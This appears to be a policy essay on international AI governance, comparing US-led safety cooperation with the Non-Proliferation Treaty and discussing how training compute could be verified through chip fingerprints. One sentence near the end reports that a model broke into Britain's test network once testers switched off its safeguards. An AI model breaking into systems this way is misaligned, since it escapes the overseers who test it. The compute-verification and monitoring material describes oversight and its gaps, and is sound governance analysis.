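French President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to have AI tested by outsiders "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

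OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, but Google, Meta and the US government did not. A middle power can therefore get a promise directly from an American developer when the US government will not make one. But the developer may not be free to keep that promise, because a White House request like the one that interrupted British model testing could stop it from sharing an alert with France.

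On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. His request gave allies nothing to sign, but an earlier vote gives some idea of where they stand. In February 2026, the UN General Assembly appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Many American allies voted with China and Russia.

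Washington rejects some joint texts, but both it and Beijing endorsed the general declaration from India's AI summit in February 2026. American allies often agree on AI rules without the United States, and sometimes with China. They have been much less willing to act without Washington on chips, where it can penalise them.

Accepting a framework with independent oversight would be a much bigger commitment for US allies than voting for a panel of scientists. If Guterres's framework required inspections of large data centres, Japan or Germany could vote for it, but most of the largest data centres are in the United States, and American companies own many of the others. Inspectors would therefore need Washington's consent to examine the industry that matters most.

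### The network of institutes

In November 2024, the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became its chair. The founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Most are American allies, but Kenya and Singapore are not.

Institutes can test models together without a treaty. The network's members did so to learn why their results differed. One institute might test a model in English and another in Swahili, for instance, or they might disagree about whether an answer was harmful.

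In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It told CAISI to focus on national security, including risks from foreign models, and to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Later that year, CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and rated them less favourably than American ones.

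In December 2025, the network dropped "safety institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over its coordination. The United States remained a member, so the network survived the change in American priorities, but it cannot make members share their best models.

These institutes already exchange testing methods with each other, and Bessent's plan would extend that practice to China, a rival. Some methods are safer to share than others. A test of whether a model hides its mistakes would help both countries and reveal few secrets, but a detailed test of whether a model can design a biological weapon might show someone what to try. Singapore, which belongs to the network and works closely with both powers, has brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on priorities for safety research.

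### The nuclear comparison

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best-known case of rivals cooperating while keeping their own alliances. It allowed the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China to keep nuclear weapons. Other members promised not to acquire them, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment by the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament.

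An American lead in nuclear weapons was not enough to produce an agreement. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it offered under the Baruch Plan to hand control of nuclear technology to an international authority and to give up its own bombs once inspections were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and it tested its own bomb in 1949. The two countries agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only after both had built thousands of weapons. This shows that a weaker rival may prefer catching up to accepting the leader's terms, though one failure does not disprove Amodei's strategy.

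NATO was an obstacle to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the early 1960s, the United States proposed a Multilateral Force, a fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by sailors from several NATO countries. It hoped the fleet would satisfy West Germany without giving the country its own bomb. The Soviet Union refused to accept an arrangement that brought West Germany closer to nuclear weapons. The United States eventually dropped the fleet, and the two superpowers agreed on treaty wording that let American weapons stay in Europe under American control. NATO set up a Nuclear Planning Group, which gave West Germany a say in nuclear policy instead of a share in the weapons.

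American protection helped persuade several allies to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including West Germany in 1969 and Japan in 1970. *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy, 2015) argues that threats mattered as much as reassurance, because the United States warned West Germany that it might lose American protection if it pursued a bomb. South Korea's history supports both explanations. It began a secret weapons programme after President Nixon withdrew an American division in 1971. A few years later, it abandoned its purchase of a French plutonium extraction plant under American pressure.

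Britain and France both built nuclear weapons even though, as NATO members, they already had American protection. France did so partly because it doubted that the United States would risk its own cities to defend Paris.

In the closest AI parallel, the United States and China would agree on limits for frontier models. US allies would give up developing their own frontier models in return for reliable access to American ones and a say in the rules. The June 2026 order against foreign users showed that Washington is far from offering this.

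### Why AI is harder to verify

The Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on inspectors who count physical material, which cannot be copied. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency treats highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as enough for one. Inspectors weigh material, seal containers and install cameras, but these methods are imperfect, as Iraq and North Korea showed.

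Model weights are easy to copy, so inspectors would do better to watch the large data centres that train models. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, describes how this might work:

1. Each AI chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the weights it is training.
2. The developer keeps a record of the whole training run.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and check that the fingerprints match the record.
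4. They repeat parts of the training to make sure that the record is honest.

The method would work only if governments knew where most advanced chips are, and suspected smuggling shows that they do not. It would also need suitable software on chips that both countries trusted. It would reveal how someone trained a model but not how they used it later.

Better training methods would weaken any fixed limit on computation. Suppose an agreement banned training runs above 10^26 operations, the threshold in the old AI Diffusion Rule, and developers became three times as efficient each year. After two years, they could train a model as capable as one at the original limit with a ninth as many operations, or about 10^25. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more companies under inspection. Limits on plutonium would need less revision because the amount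 needed for a bomb changes far more slowly.

Commercial use is an even bigger difference between nuclear technology and AI. Most nuclear power stations use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%, so inspectors can distinguish a fuel plant from a bomb programme. AI has no comparable gap. GPT-6.2 Astra helps ordinary customers write software, and the same model broke into Britain's test network when testers switched off its safeguards.

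Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, West Germany and Japan agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, which no company could sell, and kept their nuclear power industries. Under a similar treaty for frontier AI, allies would give up a commercial industry and buy its products from American companies. In return, they would probably want a share of those companies' revenue or a guaranteed supply of compute, as well as military protection.
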